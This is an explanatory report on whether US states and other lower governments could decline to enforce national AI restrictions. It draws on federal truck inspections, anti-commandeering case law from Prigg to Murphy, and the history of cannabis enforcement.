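# When states or other lower governments decline to enforce national AI restrictions

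## How a national AI rule depends on lower governments

In a federal country, the national government makes many rules that other governments enforce. In the United States, Congress or a federal agency writes these rules, and most of the inspectors, police officers and prosecutors who apply them work for a state, county or city. Truck safety, food labelling and much of drug law work this way. A national rule on artificial intelligence (AI) could also rely on state and local enforcement, and its effect would then depend partly on governments that did not write it and may dislike it.

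An *AI restriction* is a binding national rule that forbids, licenses or limits the building, release, possession or use of some AI systems. A *lower government* is a state, province, city or European Union member country that ranks below the body that made the rule. EU law obliges member countries to enforce the Union's rules, whereas the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, lets states refuse to enforce federal rules, and states have done so in several fields.

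### Four steps, and who takes them

Enforcing a rule takes four steps. First, someone has to detect a violation, by chance or by looking for it. Second, someone has to get access to the evidence or premises needed to prove it. Third, someone has to act against the violator to stop the conduct, such as through a seizure, a shutdown or an arrest. Finally, a court or an agency with the power to fine or imprison has to punish the violator.

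Truck safety is an example of how the federal government and the states divide these steps. The US Department of Transportation's Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes rules on brakes, lights, licences and driving hours, mainly for companies that cross state lines. According to FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025), 787,189 carriers were active at the end of 2023, and 418,526 of them ran a single vehicle.

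Detection happens mostly at the roadside. Inspectors examined trucks, buses and their drivers 3,011,902 times in 2023. State inspectors did 2,936,144 of these inspections and federal inspectors did 75,758. The *federal share*, the part of all enforcement actions under a rule that federal officers carry out themselves, was about 2.5 per cent. Federal staff would have had to do about forty times as many inspections to cover the whole job. The states had 13,096 inspectors and the federal government had 468, not all of them full-time. Nearly 600,000 of the inspections grew out of traffic stops for speeding or something similar, and the federal government has no highway patrol to make those stops.

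Inspectors can easily get the evidence because it is on a public road. According to J. J. Keller, a firm that sells compliance services to truckers, Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration employees and trained state, county and local officers have the same authority to inspect a vehicle and its driver on any highway open to the public. An officer who has stopped a truck can read the driver's log on the spot. In 2023 inspectors recorded 60,442 violations for false logs.

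The same officer takes the third step by issuing an out-of-service order for a serious violation, which keeps the truck and driver off the road until someone corrects the fault. In 2023, 22.6 per cent of vehicle inspections ended in such an order.

The federal government plays a large part only in punishment. The FMCSA investigates carriers, concentrating on those it rates as high risk, and can fine them, while states fine drivers and companies under their own matching laws. But the agency identifies high-risk carriers largely from roadside inspection data, most of which state officers collect. If a state stopped inspecting, federal investigators would keep their powers but have much less information to act on.

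### One state leaves out one test

California has declined to do a small part of this work. Federal regulations require commercial drivers to read and speak English well enough to understand road signs and answer officials. In 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, pressed for roadside tests. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspection agencies, then directed its estimated 12,000 certified inspectors to order drivers out of service if they failed, the trade newspaper Transport Topics reported. That August, Duffy gave California, Washington and New Mexico thirty days to enforce the rule or lose grants, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy to California, Washington, and New Mexico* (2025). "States don't get to pick and choose which federal safety rules to follow," he said.

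By October California was the only state still holding out. The FMCSA withheld $40,685,225 in inspection grants from the state, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Consequences for California’s Failure* (2025). Transport Topics' *DOT to Withhold $40M From California Over English Enforcement* reports California's defence that the regulation had not been amended to require roadside English tests and that federal guidelines do not oblige state agencies to give them.

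Duffy's remark is half right. A state may not change the federal rule, but it can decline to test drivers for compliance if it is willing to lose federal grant money. A requirement that a state must meet to receive federal funds is called a *spending condition*. Enforcing this one by withholding grants is awkward because the same grants pay for brake checks and safety audits. The California Highway Patrol did 453,321 commercial vehicle inspections in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Why California Refutes FMCSA’s ELP Enforcement Claim*, about six times as many as federal inspectors did nationwide in 2023. If losing the money led to fewer inspections, the penalty would weaken enforcement of the federal government's own truck rules.

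### What Washington may require of a state

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also override state law expressly. Lawyers call this *preemption*. Much of the American debate about AI and the states has been about preemption, and so about states that want to regulate more than the federal government does. In July 2025 the Senate defeated a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* that Congress has seldom preempted state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

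Noncooperating states pose a different problem, which preemption does little to solve. Preemption can cancel a state's statute, but it cannot make the state's officers enforce federal law. The Supreme Court's *anti-commandeering rule* bars Congress from ordering states to pass laws or administer federal programmes. Congress must instead "entice" states to carry out national policy, as the constitutional scholar David Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms*. It can offer them money, within limits on how coercive the offer may be. It can also set up a *federal fallback*, a programme that Washington runs in any state that declines to. Rubenstein writes that a fallback ensures that somebody meets the federal standard. That is true on paper, but in trucking, if every state declined at once, the fallback would be those 468 inspectors.

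Congress does not always rely on the states this heavily. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe two other arrangements. For nutrition labels, Congress wrote tough national rules around 1990 and let states enforce them but not change them. For nuclear power, a federal commission licenses the plants and keeps two of its own inspectors on site. The difference is due partly to expertise and partly to the small number of reactors, which stand at a few dozen known sites and cannot be operated unnoticed.

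### Noncooperation, obstruction, toleration

*Noncooperation* means declining to help enforce a higher government's law without blocking that government's own officers. The term fits California's conduct better than Duffy's charge that its governor was "obstructing federal law", because state inspectors left out a test that federal inspectors remained free to give. *Obstruction* means actively hindering or punishing those who enforce the higher law, which US states may not do. If Congress banned a particular AI model, a state that told its police not to look for copies would be refusing to cooperate. A state that arrested the federal agents who came looking, or fined residents for talking to them, would be obstructing.

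*Toleration* is a national government's choice to leave known violations alone, whether by memo, budget rule or postponed deadline. A 2016 federal memo, for example, relaxed enforcement of the English rule, which stayed in the regulations, and Duffy later revived enforcement. Toleration and noncooperation often occur together, since a government that has lost its local inspectors may find it less embarrassing to announce restraint than to fail in public. But they are decisions by different governments, and a new administration can end toleration in a day without gaining the help of any state officers.

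Three American disputes supply most of the evidence on noncooperation. They differ in what the states held back.

- **Cannabis.** Federal law forbids selling cannabis for recreation, while many states have legalised it under their own law. Those states withheld police work and prosecution: their officers stopped arresting and charging people for sales that the federal ban still covers.
- **Sanctuary policies.** These are state and city rules that limit help to federal immigration officers. They withhold custody, information and access, as when a local jail declines to hold a person past the normal release date, to report that date, or to let federal agents in.
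- **REAL ID.** The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for the driver's licences that people show at airport checkpoints. The states that resisted withheld administrative work, declining to check documents and issue cards to the federal standard.

Legal scholars have a name for resistance by states inside federal programmes, "uncooperative federalism", and some of them think it does the country good.

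### The kinds of AI restriction

Proposals to restrict AI differ in what they regulate, and so in where an inspector would have to go.

Some AI rules begin with training, the process in which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Rule-makers like to use it because they can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, required reports from developers whose models exceeded 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A *licence for large training runs* would go further by requiring developers to get permission before crossing such a threshold. Runs of that size need thousands of specialised chips working for weeks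 or months, and few companies can pay for them. The chips and the data centres are possible *points of control*, places in a supply chain where few firms operate and the national government can act directly.

*Approval before release* lets a developer train a model but not offer it to others until a public body agrees. The regulated party is still a company with an address, and it has a reason to seek approval because it wants to sell the product openly.

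A *ban on possessing or running a model* applies to anyone who has a copy, not only the developer. It matters most for *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers produced by training) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and they would keep working even if the company were shut down. They would be on private machines that federal officers have no routine reason to visit, and inspectors could not check for them in public the way they can stop a truck on a road.

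The last kind, a *ban on particular uses*, forbids doing a certain thing with AI, such as faking sexual images of real people or running political adverts with undisclosed synthetic footage, whoever made the system. Anybody with a phone might break such a rule. States have also passed this kind of restriction themselves more often than any other. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required disclosure of it. If a federal ban matched those laws, state officers would already be working on the same conduct, but they would not be if it banned a use their state welcomed.

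### No federal statute to test yet

As of December 2026, no US federal statute broadly restricts frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Rubenstein quotes a 2025 report to Congress that found no such law, and Congress has not passed one since. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three frontier bills were pending in early December, and one would require approval before a model's release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They add that this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but no statute written for the purpose authorises the practice.

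The White House also has an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, under which the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The news site Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it is not an AI restriction. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had already objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

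No state has yet declined to enforce a broad federal AI law, so any prediction of what would follow relies on other fields where states have refused to enforce federal law. The prediction also concerns legal designs that no one has tried. This leaves open which AI restrictions would become ineffective if lower governments didn't enforce them, and which designs would still work.

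## What American states may lawfully refuse to do

The legal part of that forecast is more certain than the rest, because the Supreme Court has ruled on state refusals since 1842. States may refuse to help enforce federal law but may not obstruct its enforcement. Judges have the most difficulty with cases involving state records, licences and courts, which fall between refusal and obstruction.

### Prigg v. Pennsylvania

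The Constitution of 1787 entitled slaveholders to recover people who escaped to free states, and a federal act of 1793 let them do it through federal judges or local magistrates. Margaret Morgan left Maryland for Pennsylvania in 1832. Five years later Edward Prigg, an agent of the woman who claimed to own her, had a state constable arrest her under a Pennsylvania magistrate's warrant. The magistrate then refused to take the case further. Prigg took Morgan and her children to Maryland anyway, and a Pennsylvania court convicted him under a state law that made such removals a felony.

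In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction under a Pennsylvania statute. The statute was void because it punished something that federal law authorised. But Justice Joseph Story also wrote for the Court that states could not "be compelled to enforce" slaveholders' right to recapture people who had escaped, because the Constitution did not give that job to any state official. The national government had to use its own officers. State magistrates could help if they chose, "unless prohibited by state legislation".

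Several northern legislatures used that last phrase to forbid state magistrates and jails to take part in recapturing people. Under the ruling, Pennsylvania could forbid its magistrates to help with a recapture, but it could not imprison Prigg for carrying one out. The American Yawp's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania, 1842* describes northern refusals as the most consistent source of conflict over states' rights in the 1840s and 1850s. Congress responded in 1850 with a harsher law that relied on federal commissioners and marshals.

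### Radioactive waste: New York v. United States

The modern rule began with low-level radioactive waste, the kind that hospitals and laboratories produce. In 1985 only three states had disposal sites for it. Congress, working from a plan by the National Governors' Association, gave the other states seven years to make their own arrangements and put three kinds of pressure on them. States that met the deadlines got a share of the surcharges on waste. States with sites could charge latecomers more and eventually turn their waste away. A state that still had no arrangement at the end had to take ownership of its producers' waste or pay them damages. New York sued, having neither built a site nor joined a regional group of states.

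In *New York v. United States* (Justia), the Supreme Court upheld the surcharges and the right to exclude waste but struck down the ownership clause. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not order New York to take the waste or to regulate it, so it could not make the state choose between the two.

Her main reason was accountability. Voters know whom to blame when Congress regulates people directly, but when it makes the states regulate for it, state officials take the public's anger and the federal officials who made the policy "may remain insulated from the electoral ramifications of their decision". She also relied on history. The delegates who wrote the Constitution considered a plan under which Congress would go on governing through the states, but rejected it for one that let Congress make law for individuals.

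The law's defenders pointed out that New York officials had supported the compromise. O'Connor answered that the limit protects individuals, so state officials cannot waive it. Justice Byron White, dissenting in part, thought it unfair to let New York out of a bargain it had already benefited from. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that Congress had long given states orders about railroads, schools, elections and the draft. Under the majority's view, even if governors lobbied for a national AI law and promised to enforce it, their successors could decline.

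### Gun checks: Printz v. United States

Congress next gave its orders to local officers instead of state legislatures. The Brady Act of 1993 required the chief law enforcement officer of each locality to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. The duty was temporary and fairly light, and it involved no policymaking. Two of these officers, Jay Printz of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued, and their suits led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

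The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress may not command state officers to administer a federal programme, and that "no case-by-case weighing of the burdens or benefits is necessary". The passage appears in the Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary written for Congress.

Even a particularly strong federal interest does not let Congress command a state to regulate. Justice O'Connor wrote in 1992 that no justice had ever suggested it would. If the interest is strong, she wrote, Congress must legislate directly and "may not conscript state governments as its agents". The same reasoning applies to the argument, which supporters of a strict AI law might make, that some AI risks are grave enough to justify requiring state police to enforce it.

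*Printz* did little practical damage to background checks on gun buyers. In her concurrence, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Printz v. United States*, O'Connor noted that sheriffs could continue the checks voluntarily and that Congress could pay states to do them under contract. The sheriffs' duty was due to expire anyway on 30 November 1998, when the FBI's computer system opened, and checks have continued since. Gun dealers hold federal licences and must request a check before they sell, so the federal government could run the checks from a central office. There is no similar checkpoint for finding unlicensed copies of an AI model on private computers.

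### Sports betting: Murphy v. NCAA

Unlike the waste law and the Brady Act, which required states to act, the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 forbade most states to "authorize" betting on sport. Congress did not make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012 and lost in court. In 2014 the state legislature tried again by repealing parts of its old ban for adults aged 21 or over at racetracks and casinos. The lower courts held that such a repeal was still an authorisation.

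In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito concluded that New Jersey's partial repeal of its sports betting ban was an authorisation, but held that Congress could not forbid it. He called the distinction between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to repeal one "empty". Six other justices joined him on this point.

Alito added an argument about money to O'Connor's argument about accountability. If Congress must pay to enforce its own law, it has some reason to compare the costs with the benefits, but it can skip that step if it can make the states enforce the law. The betting law was an example, since it did not make sports betting a federal crime and so left federal police little to do. Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* notes that a number of states legalised sports betting after the ruling.

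Alito also explained how to tell commandeering from preemption. A valid preemption clause must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors, by restricting them or by giving them a right. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1, strained the limits of preemption. It was worded as an order to states not to enforce their laws on AI models for ten years. Yet a court could have read it as giving AI companies a right to operate free of state rules, which is how Alito read a similar clause in the law that deregulated airlines.

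No such reading could save an order to state police to look for unlicensed models, because the order would regulate nobody but the state.

### Courts, databases and federal officers

State judges have less freedom than sheriffs to refuse to enforce federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme, expressly binds "the Judges in every State." During wartime price controls, Testa bought a used car in Rhode Island for $210 more than the federal ceiling price. He sued the dealer, Katt, in state court for three times the overcharge, as the federal act allowed. The state's highest court refused the claim because it saw the act as another government's penal law. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Rhode Island's courts heard similar claims under state law, so they could not refuse this one merely because it arose under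 federal law.

Scholars disagree about whether the founders expected state courts to be required to hear federal claims. Syfert's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, an index of later citations, includes a passage from a 2009 Supreme Court case that sets the view that state courts "could be commandeered" beside Story's contrary words. But *Testa* remains the law. If Congress let people sue in state court over the release of an unapproved AI model, a state that heard comparable claims of its own could not close its courts to those suits. Federal criminal charges would go to federal court anyway.

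Congress may also regulate states as owners of property, as it regulates other owners. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts the disclosure and resale of personal details in motor vehicle records. The Court upheld it in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) because the act treated states "as the owners of databases", a phrase the Constitution Annotated quotes, and covered private resellers too. On that reasoning, a state agency would have to obey a general federal ban on running a particular model. If federal law required a licence to train very large models, a state university would need one just as a company would.

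Missouri's Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021 is the most instructive recent failure. In it the legislature declared several kinds of federal gun law, including registration and some bans on possession, "invalid to this state" and forbade public officials to enforce them. Private citizens could sue a police agency for $50,000 a violation if it employed an officer who knowingly enforced those laws, or hired a former federal agent who had done so in Missouri. State officers withdrew from work with federal agents. KBIA (2025) reported that Kansas City and St. Louis fought the law from the start because it also restricted their own police.

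The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole Act in August 2024. The Act declared federal law invalid, which no state can do, and every other clause depended on that declaration. In the opinion, which is attached to the State of Missouri's *Application for Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2024), the judges still accepted that "Missouri has the power to withhold state assistance". If the state preferred to stop helping, they wrote, it could do so by lawful means and "assume political accountability for that decision".

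Missouri asked the Supreme Court whether federal judges may second-guess a state's reasons for withholding help. The justices declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. United States*. The ruling therefore remains binding only in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit. The Trump administration had urged the justices not to take the case but also wanted a narrower injunction, The Hill's *Supreme Court turns away Missouri’s bid to revive gun law* reported. Missouri Republicans were already working on a new version of the law. A version that no longer declared federal laws invalid and only told state officers not to help would probably stand. The clause about former federal agents looks weaker, because a state may not single people out for having worked for the federal government.

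The leading case on outright obstruction is *In re Neagle* (1890). In 1889 California jailed David Neagle, a deputy US marshal who had shot a man dead while guarding a Supreme Court justice. A federal court in California ordered his release, and the Supreme Court upheld that order. A state cannot prosecute a federal officer for an act that federal law authorised, so long as the officer did no more than was necessary and proper.

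### Whether Congress can demand information

*Printz* left open whether Congress can require states to report information. Many federal laws require only such reports, for example on cases of missing children, and the majority said that these laws did not raise the issue before it. Lawyers have argued about the question ever since.

The case for letting Congress require states to hand over records is that a clerk who forwards a record does not govern anyone, and that the Court in *Condon* already treated the state as an owner of records. The Court has also allowed small duties, as in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), where it upheld a law that required state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards, which the commissions could still reject. The case against is that the sheriffs in *Printz* were also doing clerical work, much of it looking up records, and the Court refused to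 make an exception for mundane tasks. Information is also not always a minor contribution, since federal truck investigators depend on state inspection data to choose their targets.

A 1996 immigration law forbids states and cities to stop their employees from sharing a person's immigration status with federal authorities. It does not require anyone to share this information, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1999 for roughly that reason. Alito's rejection of the distinction between commands and prohibitions undercut that reasoning, and judges have revisited the question in the sanctuary cases of 2025 and 2026. Until the Supreme Court takes such a case, a state that withholds information runs a fairly modest legal risk.

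O'Connor noted in *New York* that the Constitution lets federal courts direct state officials, even though Congress may not. A subpoena in a particular investigation is therefore easier to defend in court than a statute that requires every state to send in its files each month. But investigators have to know enough to ask for a subpoena, and they often learn this from routine reports.

### Mikos's benchmark, and the trouble with licences

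In *On the Limits of Supremacy* (2009), the legal scholar Robert Mikos proposed a test that sorts most of these cases, which he called the *state-of-nature benchmark*. The benchmark is the position a state would be in if it had no law on a subject and took no part in it. Congress may return a state to that position by preempting what the state has added, but it may not force the state out of that position by making it ban something or keep a ban it no longer wants.

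Mikos was writing about medical cannabis, which thirteen states then allowed. A state that repeals its own ban only returns to where it was before it passed the ban, so Congress has nothing to preempt. The federal ban stays in force, and federal officers may enforce it against anyone. Mikos said the test would also hold for sports gambling, nine years before the Supreme Court reached the same result in *Murphy*.

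Licensing is harder to justify as a refusal, because a state that licenses an activity vets applicants, issues permits and collects fees, which goes beyond removing a ban. Mikos nonetheless argued that most such regulations are also lawful. The best argument for that view is that a state that may exempt everyone from its own penalties may also exempt only those who register. *Murphy* gives this argument some support, since the Court also struck down the part of the betting law that forbade states to "license" sports gambling.

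Some courts have given states less room. In *Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), a case about a worker with a medical cannabis card, Oregon's Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the part of the state's law that authorised cannabis use, but not the part that exempted users from state criminal penalties. Courts in other states have disagreed, and the Oregon decision came before *Murphy*. Still, a state would be safer issuing a permit that promised only freedom from state prosecution than one that claimed to grant a right to do what federal law forbids. Neither permit would protect its holder from federal charges.

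### Six responses to a federal training licence

Suppose Congress required a federal licence for any training run above 10^26 operations and gave a federal agency inspectors and the power to fine violators. A state that opposed the rule might respond in six ways.

| State response | Status | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeals its own matching licence law | Lawful | *Murphy* |
| Bars its police from helping | Lawful | *Printz* |
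| Refuses to share power-use records | Doubtful | *Printz* left it open; *Condon* governs if the duty also covers private utilities |
| Licenses the runs itself | Doubtful | *Murphy*, subject to preemption |
| Fines firms that comply with the federal rule | Unlawful | *Prigg* |
| Turns federal inspectors away | Unlawful | *Neagle* |

Once the state offence is repealed, even a police chief who sympathises with the federal rule has no state charge to bring. The ban on police help also binds cities that would like to cooperate, as Missouri's did. The Missouri ruling affects only the drafting. The legislature should call its decision a policy and avoid claiming that the federal licence is void. Congress could still attach conditions to grants, within limits the Court last enforced in 2012.

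The power-use records would matter because a run of this size draws a great deal of electricity for weeks, so an unexplained load is a good clue to an undeclared run. Congress could avoid most of the legal doubt by drafting the law carefully. Private companies supply most American electricity, and Congress can require meter data from them directly. It could put city-owned utilities under the same duty, since *Condon* allows a law that treats public and private owners alike. Only records that the state alone holds, such as filings with its utility commission, would then remain in question.

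State licensing is lawful today because there is no federal licence for it to conflict with. Rubenstein writes that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law. If Congress required a federal licence, a lenient state licence would protect a developer only from state penalties, and the developer would still need the federal one. A stricter state licence could survive unless Congress displaced it. Under *Murphy*, Congress could not order the state legislature to stop issuing licences, but it could give every federally licensed developer the right to train without further permission, which would make the state's licence pointless.

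A state that fined a company for obtaining or obeying the federal licence would repeat Pennsylvania's error in prosecuting Prigg, because it would be punishing what federal law authorises. It could still fine a licensed developer for breaking ordinary rules on noise, water or building safety. Courts would have to decide when such rules had become a pretext for obstructing the licence, and a state that required many permits could delay the developer considerably before they ruled.

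Federal inspectors with lawful authority to enter a data centre may do so even if the governor objects, and a state trooper who blocked the gate would be obstructing them. But state police need not escort the inspectors, keep order outside or help carry away the servers, so a federal agency that expected resistance would have to bring enough people of its own.

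## Cannabis: a federal ban without state police

How many people a national government needs to enforce its law depends on how much of the work the states did before they stopped. This is easiest to measure for cannabis. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and Congress put marijuana, the legal term for most forms of the plant, in Schedule I, the strictest. Two dozen states and Washington, D.C., nevertheless allow adults to use it recreationally, 40 states have medical programmes, and only Idaho and Kansas ban it outright, according to ABC News' *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (2026).

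### The arithmetic of withdrawal

Suppose that in one year federal officers take F actions against a banned activity, state and local officers take S, and people commit V violations. If each action concerns a different violation, the chance that any one violation leads to action is

p = (F + S) / V

The federal share of enforcement actions is F / (F + S). When the states stop enforcing, S becomes zero and p falls to F / V, which is its old value multiplied by the federal share. To restore p to its old value, federal officers must multiply their actions by one over the federal share, even if violations don't increase.

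Federal agents made 7,276 marijuana arrests in 2007. State and local police made 872,721, according to FBI statistics compiled from police department reports, so the federal share was 0.83 per cent. If state and local police had all stopped making these arrests, federal agents would have had to make about 121 times as many to keep the risk of arrest the same. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the main federal drug police, had about 5,000 agents at the time, while state and local forces had more than 700,000 sworn officers.

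The odds of arrest were low even with the states' help. A federal household survey estimated that about 25 million people used marijuana in 2007. If each of them counts as one violation, about one violation in 28 led to an arrest, and federal arrests alone would have covered one in 3,400. The actual rates were lower because most people used the drug more than once.

The gap was smaller for sellers. About 89 per cent of the state and local arrests were for possession, which federal agents rarely pursue, and only 97,583 were for selling or growing. If every federal arrest was of a seller or grower, the federal share of those arrests was about 7 per cent, and Washington would have had to make about 14 times as many to cover them all. That would be expensive, but a government could conceivably pay for it. The federal share depends on which violations the government cares about, and a national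 government can more easily enforce a rule alone against a limited number of suppliers than against everyone who owns the product.

The calculation so far holds V fixed. In practice V rises, because a lower risk of arrest draws in people whom the old risk deterred, and the same number of federal actions then covers a smaller fraction of sellers. Suppose a market has 1,000 sellers and officers take 200 actions a year, 10 of them federal. Each seller has a one in five chance of facing action. When the states withdraw, the chance falls to one in 100. If that draws in another 1,000 sellers, it falls to one in 200, which may draw in more. The growth stops when the people still outside the market would not sell even at almost no risk.

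A simple model quantifies this feedback. Let violations be V = k / p^e, where k is a constant and e measures how strongly people respond to risk, so that a 1 per cent fall in p raises violations by about e per cent. Let A be the total number of federal and state actions in a year. Since p = A / V, it follows that p = (A / k)^(1/(1−e)). If people do not respond to risk, e is zero, and dividing A by 121 divides p by 121. If e is 0.2, an illustrative value, the exponent is 1.25, and dividing A by 121 divides p by about 400 and multiplies violations by 3.3. As e approaches 1, only the number of people who want the drug limits the fall in p.

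The household survey's later results fit this pattern. The survey found about 62 million users in 2022, roughly two and a half times the 2007 figure. But attitudes to the drug and the survey's methods both changed in between, so the lower risk of arrest probably explains only part of the growth.

An agency with few officers can do better by choosing its targets. The drug-policy scholar Mark Kleiman recommended *dynamic concentration*, which means putting all available effort on a small group until its members stop breaking the law, then moving to the next group. The agency can move on because people who have begun to comply need little further attention. The strategy works only if the agency knows who the targets are and the targets believe its threats.

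### California withdraws, and the Supreme Court upholds the ban

States began to withdraw from enforcement in November 1996, when about 56 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 215. It exempted patients with a doctor's recommendation, and their caregivers, from state penalties for possessing and growing cannabis. Federal law did not change, but local police now had less reason to make the arrests from which many federal cases start. Under Mikos's benchmark, Congress had nothing to preempt. Sellers gained much less than patients, because the measure did not provide for shops, and those that opened had to present themselves as caregivers or patients' clubs.

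The Clinton administration turned first to doctors, whom it could reach without police. Doctors need a DEA registration to prescribe controlled drugs, and federal officials threatened to revoke it if they recommended cannabis. Doctors and patients sued, and in *Conant v. Walters* (2002) a federal appeals court held that the threat violated the doctors' freedom of speech. The registration was a good point of control, but the government lost it by trying to restrict what doctors said.

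In August 2002 county deputies visited Diane Monson, a California patient, and concluded that state law allowed her six plants. Federal agents who were also there seized and destroyed the plants after a three-hour standoff. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued, arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover plants that never left home. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, reasoning that homegrown cannabis, taken together, could affect the national market.

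After *Raich*, prosecutors had the legal authority they needed, and patients and sellers could not use state law as a defence to a federal charge. But the decision did not give the federal government more officers. Agents had taken three hours to seize six plants, which also suggests how slow enforcement would be if federal agents went house by house.

Other states went further and licensed sellers. Colorado set up a statewide system for medical shops in 2010, and in November 2012 voters there and in Washington state legalised sales to any adult. A licence protected the seller from state arrest and reassured landlords and investors. It also gave federal agents the seller's name and address, information that an understaffed agency usually lacks.

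From October 2011, federal prosecutors in California used the addresses of cannabis shops to write to their landlords, warning that the government could seize the buildings. Hundreds of shops closed. This was close to Kleiman's method, and it cost little. The approach worked less well against sellers who fought back. In July 2012 prosecutors moved to seize the premises of Harborside, an Oakland shop that claimed more than 100,000 patients. The city took the shop's side in court, and the government dropped the case in 2016.

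### Toleration by memo and by budget

In August 2013 the deputy attorney general, James Cole, sent federal prosecutors a memo on states that had legalised cannabis. It listed eight enforcement priorities, including preventing sales to minors, profits for gangs, shipments to states where cannabis remained illegal, and growing on public land. Where a state regulated its sellers effectively, prosecutors should generally leave other cases to the state. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a licensed shop now had to connect the case to one of the priorities. Sellers could therefore predict fairly well how to avoid prosecution, but the memo created no legal rights, so they could not use it as a defence if they were charged anyway.

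Congress gave medical sellers firmer protection in December 2014. A *rider*, a clause attached to the annual budget law, barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), which combined ten cases from California and Washington state, a federal appeals court read the rider as barring the department from spending money to prosecute people who had fully complied with state medical law. To continue such a case, prosecutors might have to show at a hearing that the defendant had broken the state's rules.

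A judge could therefore halt the prosecution of a medical seller. The sales were still federal crimes, however, and the government generally has five years to bring charges. If Congress left the clause out of one budget, prosecutors could charge sales made while it was in force. Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause, but it never protected adult-use sellers. The House of Representatives voted in 2019 and 2020 to extend it to them, although neither measure became law.

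Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memo on 4 January 2018, three days after California's first adult-use shops opened. Prosecutors regained full discretion over adult-use sellers, who lost the only assurance they had. Little changed in practice, and Colorado's federal prosecutor said his approach would stay the same. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, held up Justice Department nominations until President Trump assured him that the state's industry was safe. Federal courts sentenced nearly 5,000 people for marijuana trafficking in the 2013 fiscal year and about 800 in 2022.

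The memo's withdrawal in January 2018 is the closest thing to a test of how much it mattered. If toleration had been the main restraint on federal prosecutors, cases should have risen afterward. They kept falling, so ending toleration was not enough to revive enforcement. The test cannot separate the effects of the other two causes, a shortage of officers and a lack of political will.

### Taxes, banks and state lines

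The federal ban kept much of its force wherever sellers needed something that only national institutions provide. The tax system is the clearest case. In 1982, after a court let a drug dealer deduct business expenses, Congress passed Section 280E of the tax code, which denies deductions to any business that traffics in a Schedule I or II drug. The business may still subtract what it paid for its stock.

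A cannabis shop with $1 million in sales that pays $600,000 for its stock and $300,000 for rent, wages and other expenses makes a profit of $100,000. An ordinary company would owe 21 per cent of that, or $21,000. Under 280E the shop can deduct only the cost of its stock, so it owes 21 per cent of $400,000, or $84,000. If its rent and wages rose by $20,000, the tax would be larger than the profit. Federal tax officials can collect this without state police because licensed sellers file returns and state regulators already track their sales. Some large sellers have disputed the tax and stopped paying it in full, but lawyers and auditors can handle those disputes without arrests.

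Banks are reluctant for a similar reason. A bank that handles the proceeds of a federal crime risks a money laundering charge. In February 2014 the Treasury issued guidance under which banks could serve cannabis businesses if they filed regular reports on those customers. Most still declined. In 2019 a little over 700 of the country's roughly 10,500 banks and credit unions reported having such customers. Colorado chartered a credit union for the industry, Fourth Corner, but only the Federal Reserve could give it the account it needed to reach the national payment system, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused. The big card networks also declined to handle cannabis sales, so many shops dealt largely in cash.

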